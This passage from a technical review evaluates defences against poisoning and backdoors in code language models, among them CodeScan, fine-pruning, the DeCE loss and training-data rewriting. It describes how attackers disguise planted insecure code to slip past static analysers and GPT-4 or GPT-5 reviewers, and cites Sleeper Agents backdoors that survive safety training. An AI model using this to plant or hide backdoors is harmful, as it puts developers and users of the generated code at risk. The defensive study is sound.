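Most of the accuracy seems to come from the reviewer model, which did nearly as well alone. The structural comparison mainly saves time and money by reducing how much code the reviewer processes. In the certificate cases that all three reviewer-based methods solved, the reviewer cost about $0.02 per scanned model as part of CodeScan, compared with $2.68 when used alone.

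CodeScan also detected all six larger models, which had up to 34 billion parameters, and six more models with two other vulnerabilities. Three trigger-inversion methods that use a model's weights found none of the targets in a sample of 20 poisoned models.

The false positive rate would probably be higher in ordinary use. Every scan stopped after six hours, so a clean model passed even if a later token would have raised a false alarm. Clean models also often write one insecure form of the network vulnerability, which they learned from tutorials. Yan and colleagues told the reviewer to ignore that form, knowing it wasn't the planted one. A real defender wouldn't know this, and an attacker could choose the form that the defender ignores.

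CodeScan detects when a model consistently writes insecure code, but it can't tell whether an attacker or poor training data is the cause. That may not matter to someone deciding whether to use the model, but it does matter to someone using a positive result as evidence of an attack.

The defender also has to choose which vulnerabilities to scan for. Each extra scan takes time and adds a chance of a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 7.41% per scan, a clean model scanned for 15 vulnerabilities would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. The scan would miss a target that isn't a vulnerability unless the defender thought to ask the reviewer about it.

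Good prompts are also necessary, and those used in these tests may have been unusually suitable. Two of the researchers, Shenao Yan and Yuan Hong, had also worked on CodeBreaker, and the team took the poisoned data and the clean prompts from datasets released with that attack. A defender who collected prompts from public code might not match the attacker's chosen context as closely.

### CodeScan against an informed attacker

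Yan and colleagues ran three tests in which the attacker tries to evade CodeScan. In the first, the attacker looks for a poisoning rate high enough for the attack to work but too low for CodeScan to reconstruct the target. They fine-tuned CodeLlama on 80,000 samples with the explicit cross-site scripting attack, varying the poisoning rate from 0.2% to 5% for the backdoor and from 0.175% to 4.2% for trigger-free poisoning.

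CodeScan could recover the target at every tested poisoning rate where the attack often succeeded, and even at rates where it rarely did. The model seems to learn how the target continues before it reliably learns when to start writing it. If this holds generally, an attacker can't hide the target by using less poison without also making the attack unreliable.

This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model family, one vulnerability and the least disguised of the attacks. Yan and colleagues also gave CodeScan the correct first token. A full scan would eventually reach that token, but it might take more than six hours. In a separate test on a model with three planted vulnerabilities, CodeScan found one in about three minutes but took nearly five and a half hours to find another.

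In the second test, the attacker trained one CodeLlama model to produce three differently structured targets for the same vulnerability, all with the same trigger. The table shows how many of 20 prompts containing the trigger led to each target.

| Target | CodeScan | In the first suggestion | In the first three | In the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Found in 158 seconds | 3 | 7 | 8 |
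| Disguised against static analysis | Found in 583 seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Disguised against GPT-4 as well | Missed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Yan and colleagues see a trade-off between hiding and reliability, because more varied targets are harder to detect but appear less often. The table only partly supports this. The missed target was unreliable, but so was the second target, which CodeScan found. A target that appears for two prompts in 20 could still do a lot of damage in a widely used model. Here, the user would have been safe anyway, because finding either of the other targets is enough to reject the model.

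The third test used the target disguised to evade GPT-5, which GPT-5 mini had failed to diagnose correctly. CodeScan recovered the target's code from a poisoned CodeLlama model, but Yan and colleagues again supplied the first token. They also had to recognise the vulnerability by hand because they had no reviewer strong enough. The structural comparison worked, but an automatic scan that relied on GPT-5 mini would probably have passed the model as clean.

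CodeScan, like BAIT, assumes that the first token of the target is enough to make the model generate the rest. None of the three tests included an attack on this assumption, but results from two of the TrojanPuzzle models suggest that it can fail. In those models, the target reused a word from the trigger. Without the trigger in the prompt, the models left that word out, and CodeScan recovered only broken code.

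## Retraining, pruning and rewriting to remove a backdoor

A scanner such as CodeScan can show that a model is poisoned, but it doesn't make the model safer. The owner can discard the model and train another, which is expensive and fails if the poison is still in the data. Alternatively, a defender can try to remove the planted behaviour, or keep the model from learning it, without identifying the poisoned samples. They can retrain the finished model on trusted code, change the loss during training, or rewrite the data beforehand.

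### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is further training on clean code. Clean samples don't pair the trigger with the target, so the model may gradually lose the connection. Researchers often add a pruning step, and call the combination fine-pruning:

1. Run clean code through the model and record how active each internal unit is on average.
2. Remove the least active units, for example the bottom 4%.
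3. Fine-tune what remains on clean code to restore the model's performance.

Pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on units that stay mostly inactive until the trigger appears. Trigger-free poisoning breaks this assumption, because the planted behaviour shows up on ordinary code. The assumption may be weak for backdoors too. The 2024 survey by Yang, Fan and colleagues cites Hussain and colleagues, who found that triggers had little effect on code models' activations.

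Schuster and colleagues fine-pruned their poisoned completion models. This seemed to remove the attack, but it lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on GPT-2 and 6.9 on Pythia. Even the 2.3-point drop was about three times the average drop from the poisoning itself.

Aghakhani and colleagues had less success. They pruned 4% of the units and fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the data), once with clean reference data and once with reference data that included poison. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions was insecure. The starting rates are higher than the earlier figures, which were averages over four vulnerabilities.

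| Attack | Before repair | After repair with clean data | After repair with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| Covert | 77.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 25% | 25% |

Pruning 8% of the units instead of 4% gave similar results. In one run, none of the rates had fallen after only three epochs. The later drop therefore seems to be due mostly to the long retraining rather than the pruning.

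*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports a better outcome with 3 GB of clean code. Fine-pruning worked against all the attacks tested except one, which promoted weak password hashing, and it made that attack much weaker. The repaired models did as well as before on ordinary tasks, or slightly better. Pruning 8% again worked no better than pruning 4%, except against the attack that partly survived.

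The survey concludes that fine-tuning and pruning are ineffective against unseen attacks and may harm normal performance. That is too sweeping, since it cites Schuster and colleagues, who found that the method worked but had a significant drawback. The amount of clean training data probably explains some of the disagreement. In the work on formatting triggers, training on 8,000 secure scripts, which is probably far less code than 3 GB, left most of the backdoor in place. But the experiments also used different models and attacks, so they can't show how much clean code is enough.

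### Insecure code that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known evidence that retraining can fail to remove a backdoor. They trained language models to write malicious code when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The backdoor survived subsequent safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well.

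A likely reason is that safety training corrects the behaviour a model shows during that training, and a backdoor has no visible effect without its trigger. EliBadCode's results fit this explanation, since retraining worked far better when it included the recovered trigger.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* in arguing that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. The fine-pruning results suggest that this claim is too strong for code models, at least when the defender has plenty of clean code. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues also controlled the whole training process, whereas someone who poisons a public dataset doesn't. Their experiment shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that every backdoor would survive every kind of retraining, or how the safety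 training of 2026 would perform.

The follow-ups that Halloran and Bhatt describe are about detection. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2024 that a simple classifier applied to a model's activations might expose sleeper agents. In 2025, Yan, Mo and colleagues found this kind of detection brittle and heavily dependent on the poisoning rate.

### A loss that gives unlikely code less weight

Preventing the model from learning the backdoor avoids having to remove it. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that code models learn the ordinary task first and the backdoor later. In one of their tests, the attack success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch.

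They blame the standard cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the recorded token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope is −1/p. The slope is −2 when p is 0.5 but −10,000 when p is 0.0001, so a poisoned token that the model considers very unlikely could dominate training. Their replacement, DeCE, mixes part of the recorded answer into the model's prediction:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ y′ₜᵢ log p′ₜᵢ,

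p′ = α^epoch p + (1 − α^epoch) y′,

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/V.

T is the number of tokens in the output, V is the size of the vocabulary, and y is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others. The defaults are α = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Because p′ always includes some of the recorded answer, it can't approach zero for that token. If we ignore ε, the slope can't be steeper than α^epoch/(1 − α^epoch), which is 99 in the first epoch and about 4.5 in the twentieth.

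This explanation leaves out a step. Training doesn't adjust p directly. It adjusts a raw score, which the softmax function turns into a probability, and the slope of that function is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes shows that ordinary cross-entropy pushes up the raw score of the recorded token with a force of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. With a = α^epoch, and still ignoring ε, the force under DeCE is

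ap(1 − p)/(ap + 1 − a).

| Probability of the recorded token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

DeCE therefore trains almost normally on plausible tokens and hardly at all on very unlikely ones. This protects the model only if it keeps assigning the attacker's target a very low probability. Insecure code made of common tokens may not stay that unlikely, and a token with a probability of 1% still has about half its usual effect on training in the first epoch. Training so little on very unlikely tokens could also make the model slow to learn rare but legitimate code.

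DeCE was almost perfect in the tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 125 to 350 million parameters to generate or repair code, using three datasets and three kinds of trigger per dataset. They poisoned 5% of the two small generation datasets and 1% of the larger repair dataset. The table shows averages over all 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. BKI filters out samples containing suspicious keywords, In-trust and GCE are earlier loss functions designed for unreliable labels, and moderate-fitting limits how closely the model fits the data.

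| Defence | Attack success rate | BLEU on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 65.7 |
| In-trust | 74% | 62.4 |
| BKI | 70% | 63.0 |
| Moderate-fitting | 24% | 56.8 |
| GCE | 6% | 64.3 |
| DeCE | 0% | 65.9 |

DeCE cut the attack success rate to zero in 43 combinations and to 0.05% in the other two. It stopped the program-specific triggers that spectral signatures had handled poorly. Without DeCE, those triggers succeeded 90% to 97% of the time on the repair task. The same models averaged a BLEU score of 67.1 when trained on unpoisoned data, about one point higher than with DeCE. DeCE also worked on three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. On a larger dataset, at a poisoning rate that the paper gives as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places, it cut CodeLlama's attack success rate on one benchmark from 63% to 1%. CodeLlama then solved 31.7% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 32.9%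 for the clean model.

These results cover a narrow range of targets. The generation tests on the two small datasets used one kind of unsafe database query, and the repair tests used an endless loop. An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the target, so a reworded version of the same flaw could have counted as a failure. The small datasets each had only 200 test samples, and zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%.

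The defender also has to choose α. Raising it improves performance on clean inputs but weakens the defence against the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can measure only the first effect. Yang, Zhou and colleagues recommend a range of 0.985 to 0.995, based on tests with known triggers. They discuss an attacker who responds to DeCE by adding more poisoned samples, but they didn't test this.

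### Rewriting the training data

Halloran and Bhatt have a language model rewrite every training sample, so the defender needs neither a special loss nor a decision about which samples are poisoned. Their method, open-book benign rewriting, works as follows:

1. Convert the sample into a vector and find the three most similar texts in a trusted collection.
2. Give a rewriting model the sample, the three texts and an instruction to remove harmful content.
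3. Replace the sample with the rewritten version and fine-tune on the new dataset.

Their argument for showing the rewriter trusted examples comes from Bayes' theorem. If b stands for the examples, the odds that the rewriter works in a "benign" mode instead of a "malicious" one become

new odds = [P(b | benign) / P(b | malicious)] × old odds.

If the old odds are 3 to 1 and the ratio in brackets is 2, the new odds are 6 to 1, and the probability of a benign rewrite rises from 75% to 86%. Halloran and Bhatt describe the improvement as guaranteed, but their proof assumes that the examples come from a benign collection and that the ratio therefore exceeds 1. If an attacker has poisoned the collection and the ratio falls to 0.5, the probability drops to 60%, which is worse than using no examples.

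The tests used two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Five backdoor attacks aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests, and each training dataset had 400 poisoned samples and 400 clean ones. The method lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without examples lowered it to 40.2%. CROW, which changes the training procedure to keep a model's layers consistent, left it at 68.6%, and CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, left it at 49.0%.

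The examples mattered more against trigger-free poisoning. When Halloran and Bhatt mixed 2% harmful samples into a set of 5,000, the models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 69%. Rewriting without examples lowered this only to 60%. Rewriting with examples lowered it to 31%, still more than twice the original rate. Rewriting a separate clean dataset with examples didn't lower the models' average score on seven language benchmarks.

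None of these tests involved code. One attack borrowed its trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, but the test measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether it wrote insecure programs. The instruction to the rewriter concerns malicious or toxic content, but an insecure program usually looks like ordinary technical text. To repair it, the rewriter would have to recognise the flaw, which language-model reviewers sometimes fail to do, and keep the program working.

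Yang, Zhou and colleagues give a warning about the second requirement. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the descriptions given to trained code generators. Against CodeT5, the attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 10%, but the BLEU score also fell, from above 70 to about 44. Training the generators on paraphrased descriptions too might reduce that loss, but neither paper tested this.

Rewriting can also leave part of a trigger behind, and some incomplete triggers still work. Ye and colleagues planted backdoors whose trigger combined two restructured patterns, then tested inputs with only one of them. In eight of nine pairs, removing the weaker pattern lowered the attack success rate by less than five percentage points, while removing the stronger one lowered it by 39 to 69 points.

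Computing time may be a smaller obstacle than Ye and colleagues suggest. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter processed 800 samples in about 68 seconds on one graphics processor, so a million would take about a day. A code corpus would take considerably longer, because they capped each rewritten sample at 256 tokens, which would cut off many functions and most source files.

### How much clean data a defence needs

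The survey's second criticism of poisoning defences is that they commonly assume access to the original clean dataset, which privacy and ownership often rule out. This criticism applies fairly well to fine-pruning. Schuster and colleagues used a held-out part of their own clean data, and the 3 GB used in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* also came from a held-out set. That paper compares the difficulty of obtaining enough clean data to that of training the original model.

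The complaint is exaggerated when applied to the whole field. Most of the defences examined so far need much less, although they have other requirements.

| Defence | Clean reference data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | A large code corpus | Access to the model's weights |
| Open-book rewriting | A trusted collection to search | The training data and a rewriting model |
| KillBadCode | About 2,000 snippets | The training data and a suitable tokenizer |
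| EliBadCode | About 30 samples per label | The model's weights |
| CodeScan | About 20 prompts per vulnerability | A choice of which vulnerabilities to look for |
| Spectral signatures | None | The training data and a guess at the poisoning rate |
| DeCE | None | Control over training |

The survey also states that representation-based filters need a small clean dataset, but spectral signatures and activation clustering, as first proposed, use only the suspect data. Voting over separately trained models doesn't need clean data either.

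Clean data from another source can be good enough, as it was for KillBadCode in one test. Halloran and Bhatt also took their trusted examples from a general collection unrelated to the attacks. The tests of CodeScan didn't cover clean data from another source.

Poison in the reference data is a more serious problem, because a defender who collects "clean" code from public repositories may also collect some of the attacker's samples. In the fine-pruning test by Aghakhani and colleagues, poisoned reference data left the success rates of two attacks 10 and 15 percentage points higher than clean data did, and made no difference to the third. Poison could affect KillBadCode more, since a 4-gram model trained on snippets containing the trigger would no longer score the trigger as unnatural. A person can check 20 prompts for poison by reading them, and perhaps 2,000 snippets, but not 3 GB of code.

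## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

In most tests of these defences, researchers measured how much poison a defence removed, using published attacks that its designer had already seen. A later attacker may know the defence and could, for example, download KillBadCode and run it on draft samples before uploading any.

A score on known attacks is an average, whereas security depends on the best attack available. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A typical results table reports

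(1/n) Σ S(aᵢ, d)

over n published attacks. A defender with an intelligent opponent needs to know the maximum of S(a, d) over all the attacks within that opponent's means, including those nobody has written yet. Researchers can't compute this maximum. They can only estimate it by trying hard to break the defence. Running the same attacks in more settings adds little, so the number of scenarios in a paper can mislead. Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify in 48 scenarios, but these combined only four attacks with two poisoning rates, two models and three tasks.

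Random testing is also poor at finding rare weaknesses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker looks for it on purpose.

### Lessons from adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Their advice came out of years of failed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. The assumption is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883. The defender may still keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues call stopping attacks that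 ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

The rule about secrets applies to KillBadCode, whose user might hope to protect it by hiding the clean reference snippets. Sun and colleagues chose those snippets at random three times for the code-repair task. Recall was 100% each time, and the average false positive rate stayed between 2.2% and 2.5%. This stability is good for the defender, but it suggests that an attacker could collect similar snippets and build nearly the same filter.

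*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three rounds in which researchers re-examined published defences. Carlini and Wagner first examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of these only obscured the gradients, which an attack follows to find a damaging change, and did not fix the underlying weakness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

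| Researchers | Defences examined | Defences circumvented |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 |

Only two of the 32 defences withstood the attacks. This rate may not apply to defences in general, because the researchers didn't choose them at random. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, picked defences from leading conferences that illustrated different ideas. Most of their thirteen gave no extra protection. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

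The third round is the most instructive because nearly all of the thirteen defences had already passed an adaptive test by their own designers. The share of defences with such a test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence. Others had optimised a quantity that could reach its best possible value without the attack fooling the model. KillBadCode's adaptive test has much the same flaw, since its attackers made triggers score as natural under CodeBERT while the filter used a 4-gram model.

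Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques to attack thirteen defences. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains, has held up best. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it still works poorly on large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers have since found that some language-model defences also stopped published attacks but failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

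### When the attacker has to move first

Someone using adversarial examples attacks a model that is already in use, and can adjust an input, look at the effect and try again, often a thousand times or more. A poisoner has to plant the samples before training and can't revise a file once the developer has copied it. The developer can choose a filter afterwards, perhaps one that didn't exist when the poisoner was working.

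In principle, this order can only help the defender:

maxₐ min_d S(a, d) ≤ min_d maxₐ S(a, d).

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply. On the right, the defender commits first. The table gives invented attack success rates for two kinds of poison and two filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison 1 | 90% | 5% |
| Poison 2 | 10% | 80% |

If the defender commits first, filter B is the better choice, but the attacker then uses poison 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker commits first and the defender recognises the poison, the attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time, but a defender who recognised the poison could just delete it. A defender who can't recognise the poison and can use only one filter does best by choosing at random, with filter A used about 48% of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to about 46%.

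The defender could run both filters. This should keep either poison's success rate at 10% or lower, but it would also discard more clean code. Three filters that each wrongly flag 8% of clean samples would together discard about 22% of them if their errors were independent.

Le and colleagues could tune spectral signatures so well only because they already knew the attack. Language-model reviewers provide better evidence that a defender gains from acting after the attacker, because GPT-5 mini recognised most of the vulnerabilities disguised to evade GPT-4 without anyone having to identify the disguise first.

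The computing needed to test poison may also give the defender an advantage. The attacker has to train a model to learn whether poison both survives a filter and plants the backdoor. Le and colleagues' 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, or about five hours each. At that rate, a thousand trials would take 5,000 hours, which a well-funded attacker could afford. Repeated trials on a large commercial model would cost far more, so the attacker would have to practise on a small model and hope that the poison also worked on the large one.

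An attacker can test many filters without training a model, though. KillBadCode can screen a whole dataset in as little as five minutes, and a static analyser runs quickly on a single file. The time and compute needed for training therefore protect methods that depend on a trained model, such as spectral signatures and CodeScan, more than methods that only read code.

The attacker may also get more than one attempt, because developers train new versions on fresh data and the attacker can try to contribute to each one. A defender whose filter misses the poison gets no warning and may go on using the same filter. Acting after the attacker is therefore an advantage for developers who keep their old data, screen it again with new tools and are willing to retrain, but it does little for someone who filters once with a well-known public tool and then releases the model.

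### Who has tested what

The table covers the main defences for code and includes only attacks that were adaptive in the strict sense. The researchers who developed the CodeBreaker attack tested the last two defences.

| Defence | Did its designers test an adaptive attack? | What the attacker knew | What the attacker varied | Models trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, tuned for code | No | – | – | – | – |
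| KillBadCode | Yes | How the filter works | How natural the trigger looks | None reported | Average recall of 95–96%; attack success not reported |
| EliBadCode | Yes | The trigger length it searches for | Trigger length | At least 2 | Attack success of 5–9% after repair |
| DeCE | No, only discussed one | – | – | – | – |
| CodeScan | Yes | How the scanner works | Poisoning rate, number of targets, disguise | 20 | Missed one target of three; one disguise defeated the reviewer model |
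| Static analysers | No, outsiders did | Three specific analysers | Form of the insecure code | None needed to create the disguise | All three missed the code |
| GPT-4 as reviewer | No, outsiders did | GPT-4 itself | Form of the insecure code | None needed to create the disguise | GPT-4 recognised 12% without a hint |

Defences did much better in their designers' own tests than in tests by outsiders. This may be partly because some defences are better than others, but some designers also didn't test the assumption their method most depends on. For example, EliBadCode searches for triggers that are names, and its designers only tried longer names. CodeScan's designers did test its central assumption, that the first token of a target leads the model to generate the rest. They looked for a poisoning rate at which the attack would work but the first token would not lead to the rest, and found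 none.

Yan and colleagues did the most thorough work, but they used 18 of their 20 models to test only the poisoning rate, at nine values with a trigger and nine without. They measured success on 20 prompts per model. Even if an attack fails on all 20, its true success rate could be as high as about 14%, so a result of zero doesn't show that the attack is harmless.

Tests of unseen attacks are more common and have exposed many failures. For example, spectral signatures, at their earlier settings, failed against program-specific triggers, and representation-based detectors failed against restructured code.

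The 2024 survey's claim that adaptive attacks easily get past code defences is therefore well supported if "adaptive" means only "unseen". In the strict sense of the word, it is well supported only for defences that look for known forms of insecure code. CodeBreaker shows this most clearly, and Aghakhani and colleagues had already built two attacks around text that static analysers skip. Some of the survey's evidence fits neither sense. For defences that filter or add to a model's prompts, Yang and colleagues cite a paper that proposed two such defences against its own attack and found both inadequate.

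Spectral signatures on code and DeCE don't appear to have been strictly tested against adaptive attacks, and KillBadCode has had only a weak test of this kind. Many defences against adversarial examples failed once attackers adapted to them, so it is reasonable to assume by default that an untested defence will fail against an attacker who knows it. The comparison isn't exact, because attackers crafting adversarial examples could measure how each small change affected the finished model, which a poisoner usually can't do.

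### How a single threshold can mislead

A filter usually has a setting that trades missed poison against false alarms, and researchers often report results at only one value. KillBadCode's setting is the number of suspicious tokens on its list. Sun and colleagues tried values from five to 25 and found that recall on known attacks stopped improving at ten, while extra tokens beyond that only added false alarms. A longer list might have caught the 4–5% of samples that escaped in their adaptive test, but they don't report results for one.

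Comparisons between defences also depend on how their thresholds were chosen. Yan and colleagues set BAIT's threshold at 0.85 after looking at its scores on models whose targets they knew. Many wrong targets scored above 0.85 and a fair number of correct ones scored below it, so a different threshold would have changed the mix of false positives and false negatives.

In a hypothetical example, a dataset has 100,000 samples, 500 of them poisoned, and the backdoor works if at least 100 poisoned samples survive the filter.

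| Clean samples discarded | Known attack: recall | Known attack: poisoned samples left | Adaptive attack: recall | Adaptive attack: poisoned samples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 50 | 20% | 400 |
| 8% | 98% | 10 | 70% | 150 |
| 12% | 99% | 5 | 84% | 80 |
| 30% | 100% | 0 | 90% | 50 |

A designer who looked only at the known attack might choose the 2% setting, which stops that attack and keeps the most clean code but is the worst setting in the table against the adaptive attack. If the designer chose 8% instead and reported only that row, a recall of 70% might look like partial protection, although the backdoor would still work. The full curve shows that discarding another 4% of the clean code would stop both attacks.

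It also shows that the margin is small. If the attacker planted 700 samples and recall stayed the same, 112 would survive at the 12% setting, enough for the backdoor to work. Testers should therefore measure the curve again with different amounts of poison.

### A test protocol for defenders

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker should know the whole defence, apart from secrets that the defender can easily replace. The statement should also say how many samples the attacker can plant, whether the attacker controls their labels, and whether more can follow later. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated conditions doesn't count as breaking the defence. A trigger in a comment, for example, doesn't refute KillBadCode, which covers only code, but its users still need to know about the gap.

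2. Identify the assumption that the defence most depends on, and attack that first. If the defence computes a score, at least one test should try to lower that exact score. Testers should start with the simplest attack that could work, since it is easier to see why a simple attack failed.

3. Report the attack success rate after the defence next to recall and the false positive rate, and give the rate for a clean model as well. For a filter, this means retraining on what remains.

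4. Publish the full trade-off curve for both known and adaptive attacks, and say how the designers chose the recommended setting. If they used poisoned samples to choose it, they should test it on attacks that played no part in the choice.

5. Measure false positives at realistic poisoning rates. Sun and colleagues varied the rate in one test from 1% up to 50%, but rates below 1% would be harder for a filter that relies on repeated tokens. Papers should also define their terms. Le and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of flagged samples that are clean. If a filter flags 1,500 of 100,000 samples, including all 1,000 poisoned ones, that figure is 33%, while the usual false positive rate is 0.5%.

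6. Repeat the whole experiment, including the choice of poisoned samples and the training run, with different random seeds. If an attack works in a fraction q of training runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 30%, a single run misses the danger 70% of the time, three runs 34% and ten runs about 3%. Repetition is expensive: running Le and colleagues' experiments five times would take 6,300 processor hours. Testers can save money by repeating only the strongest attacks.

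7. Have independent researchers attack the defence, with enough time to tailor the attack to it. They should report their failed attempts too, so that readers can judge how hard they tried. The designers should see the results before publication and have a chance to point out mistakes.

8. Release the code, the settings and both the clean and the poisoned models, with the poisoned ones clearly labelled. Tramèr and colleagues could re-examine thirteen defences because the designers of every one had published their code or shared it on request. Access to the original code might also have prevented the conflicting results for CodeDetector. Yan and colleagues say they will release CodeScan and the attacked models after an internal review, which would let others test the scanner without training more than a hundred models first.

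## What can be guaranteed without knowing the attack's pattern

Testing can show that a defence fails against an informed attacker, but it can't prove that the defence will work against future attackers. A guarantee would have to cover every form of poison, including those nobody has thought of yet. A filter that tries to identify poisoned samples in a dataset can't provide this guarantee unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

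### A backdoor can be an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with photographs. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat". A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat is a trigger, but each altered picture is also a fairly believable, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat. If real cat owners liked hats, much the same dataset could have arisen without an attacker. A filter that uses only the dataset must classify it the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

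Some datasets contain triggers even before anyone poisons them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives further examples from unpoisoned image models.

The same thing seems to happen in code. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searched for triggers in cleanly trained code models across 44 combinations of model, task and target, and found them common. These natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones, but inputs containing their triggers were harder to distinguish from clean inputs by their representations. The paper traces some of these backdoors to biased training data, in which certain names occur mostly with one label.

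It's less clear that all these triggers are natural. The search was a form of trigger inversion, which can also return blind spots that have little to do with the training data. The triggers carried over to other models fine-tuned on the same dataset, as expected if they come from biased data. But they also carried over between models with the same design but different training data, which biased data explains less well.

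Filters can still be useful, but each one depends on an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues list the usual ones: that poisoned samples look different inside the model, that the trigger has a certain size or shape, and that poisoned samples don't help the model with clean inputs.

Code also gives a defender information that the photographs don't, because code can be harmful in itself, unlike the label "cat". A weak encryption mode is a problem even if an honest programmer wrote it, so someone who wants to remove all insecure code doesn't have to decide which of it an attacker planted. The argument matters more for classifiers, and for attacks with goals such as promoting one company's library, where only the contributor's intention separates poison from ordinary code.

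### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, tied to what the attacker needs. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the recorded label on samples with some feature, when exactly k other training samples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such sample. A working backdoor needs a low score without poison and a high score with it, so the score has to rise steeply somewhere in between. The assumption is that no other feature shared by equally many samples is as strong as the trigger. If one were, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's own.

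The method looks for the strongest feature without knowing what it is:

1. Train many models on random halves of the dataset and note which samples each model saw.
2. For every sample z, fit a linear formula that predicts the score on z from the samples present in training. The weight w(z, i) estimates how much sample i raises the score on z.
3. Search for a group G of p samples, out of n in total, that raise one another's scores more than the other samples do. The search maximises the sum over z in G of (1/p) Σ w(z, i) for i inside G, minus (1/(n − p)) Σ w(z, i) for i outside G.
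4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes, and delete the 10% of samples that turn up in the groups most often.

In eight poisoning experiments on CIFAR-10, the poisoned models labelled between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After filtering with the new method and retraining, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images was 31% or lower in three of the experiments. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help with clean inputs, did slightly better than the new method in six experiments but reached only 71% in another.

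The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Suppose 500 poisoned samples raise the score by 10, and the first 200 account for the whole rise. A random half of the data contains about 250 of them, so one more makes no difference and the trigger's strength is zero. A random 30% contains about 150, where the strength is 0.05. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by switching to 30% subsets, but they diagnosed it by looking at samples they knew to be poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes, and an attacker could cause the same problem by planting more poisoned samples than the backdoor needs.

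Rare idioms would probably cause more trouble in code. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little. Code has many features that are similarly rare. For example, a file that uses an obscure library greatly improves the model's ability to call that library, because few other files use it. By this definition the library is a strong feature, and the filter might delete every file that uses it.

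This also takes more computing power than most developers have. Each experiment required 100,000 small image models. Le and colleagues' runs with small code models took about five processor hours each. Even if using half the data halved that time, 100,000 runs would take 250,000 hours, or more than 28 years on one processor.

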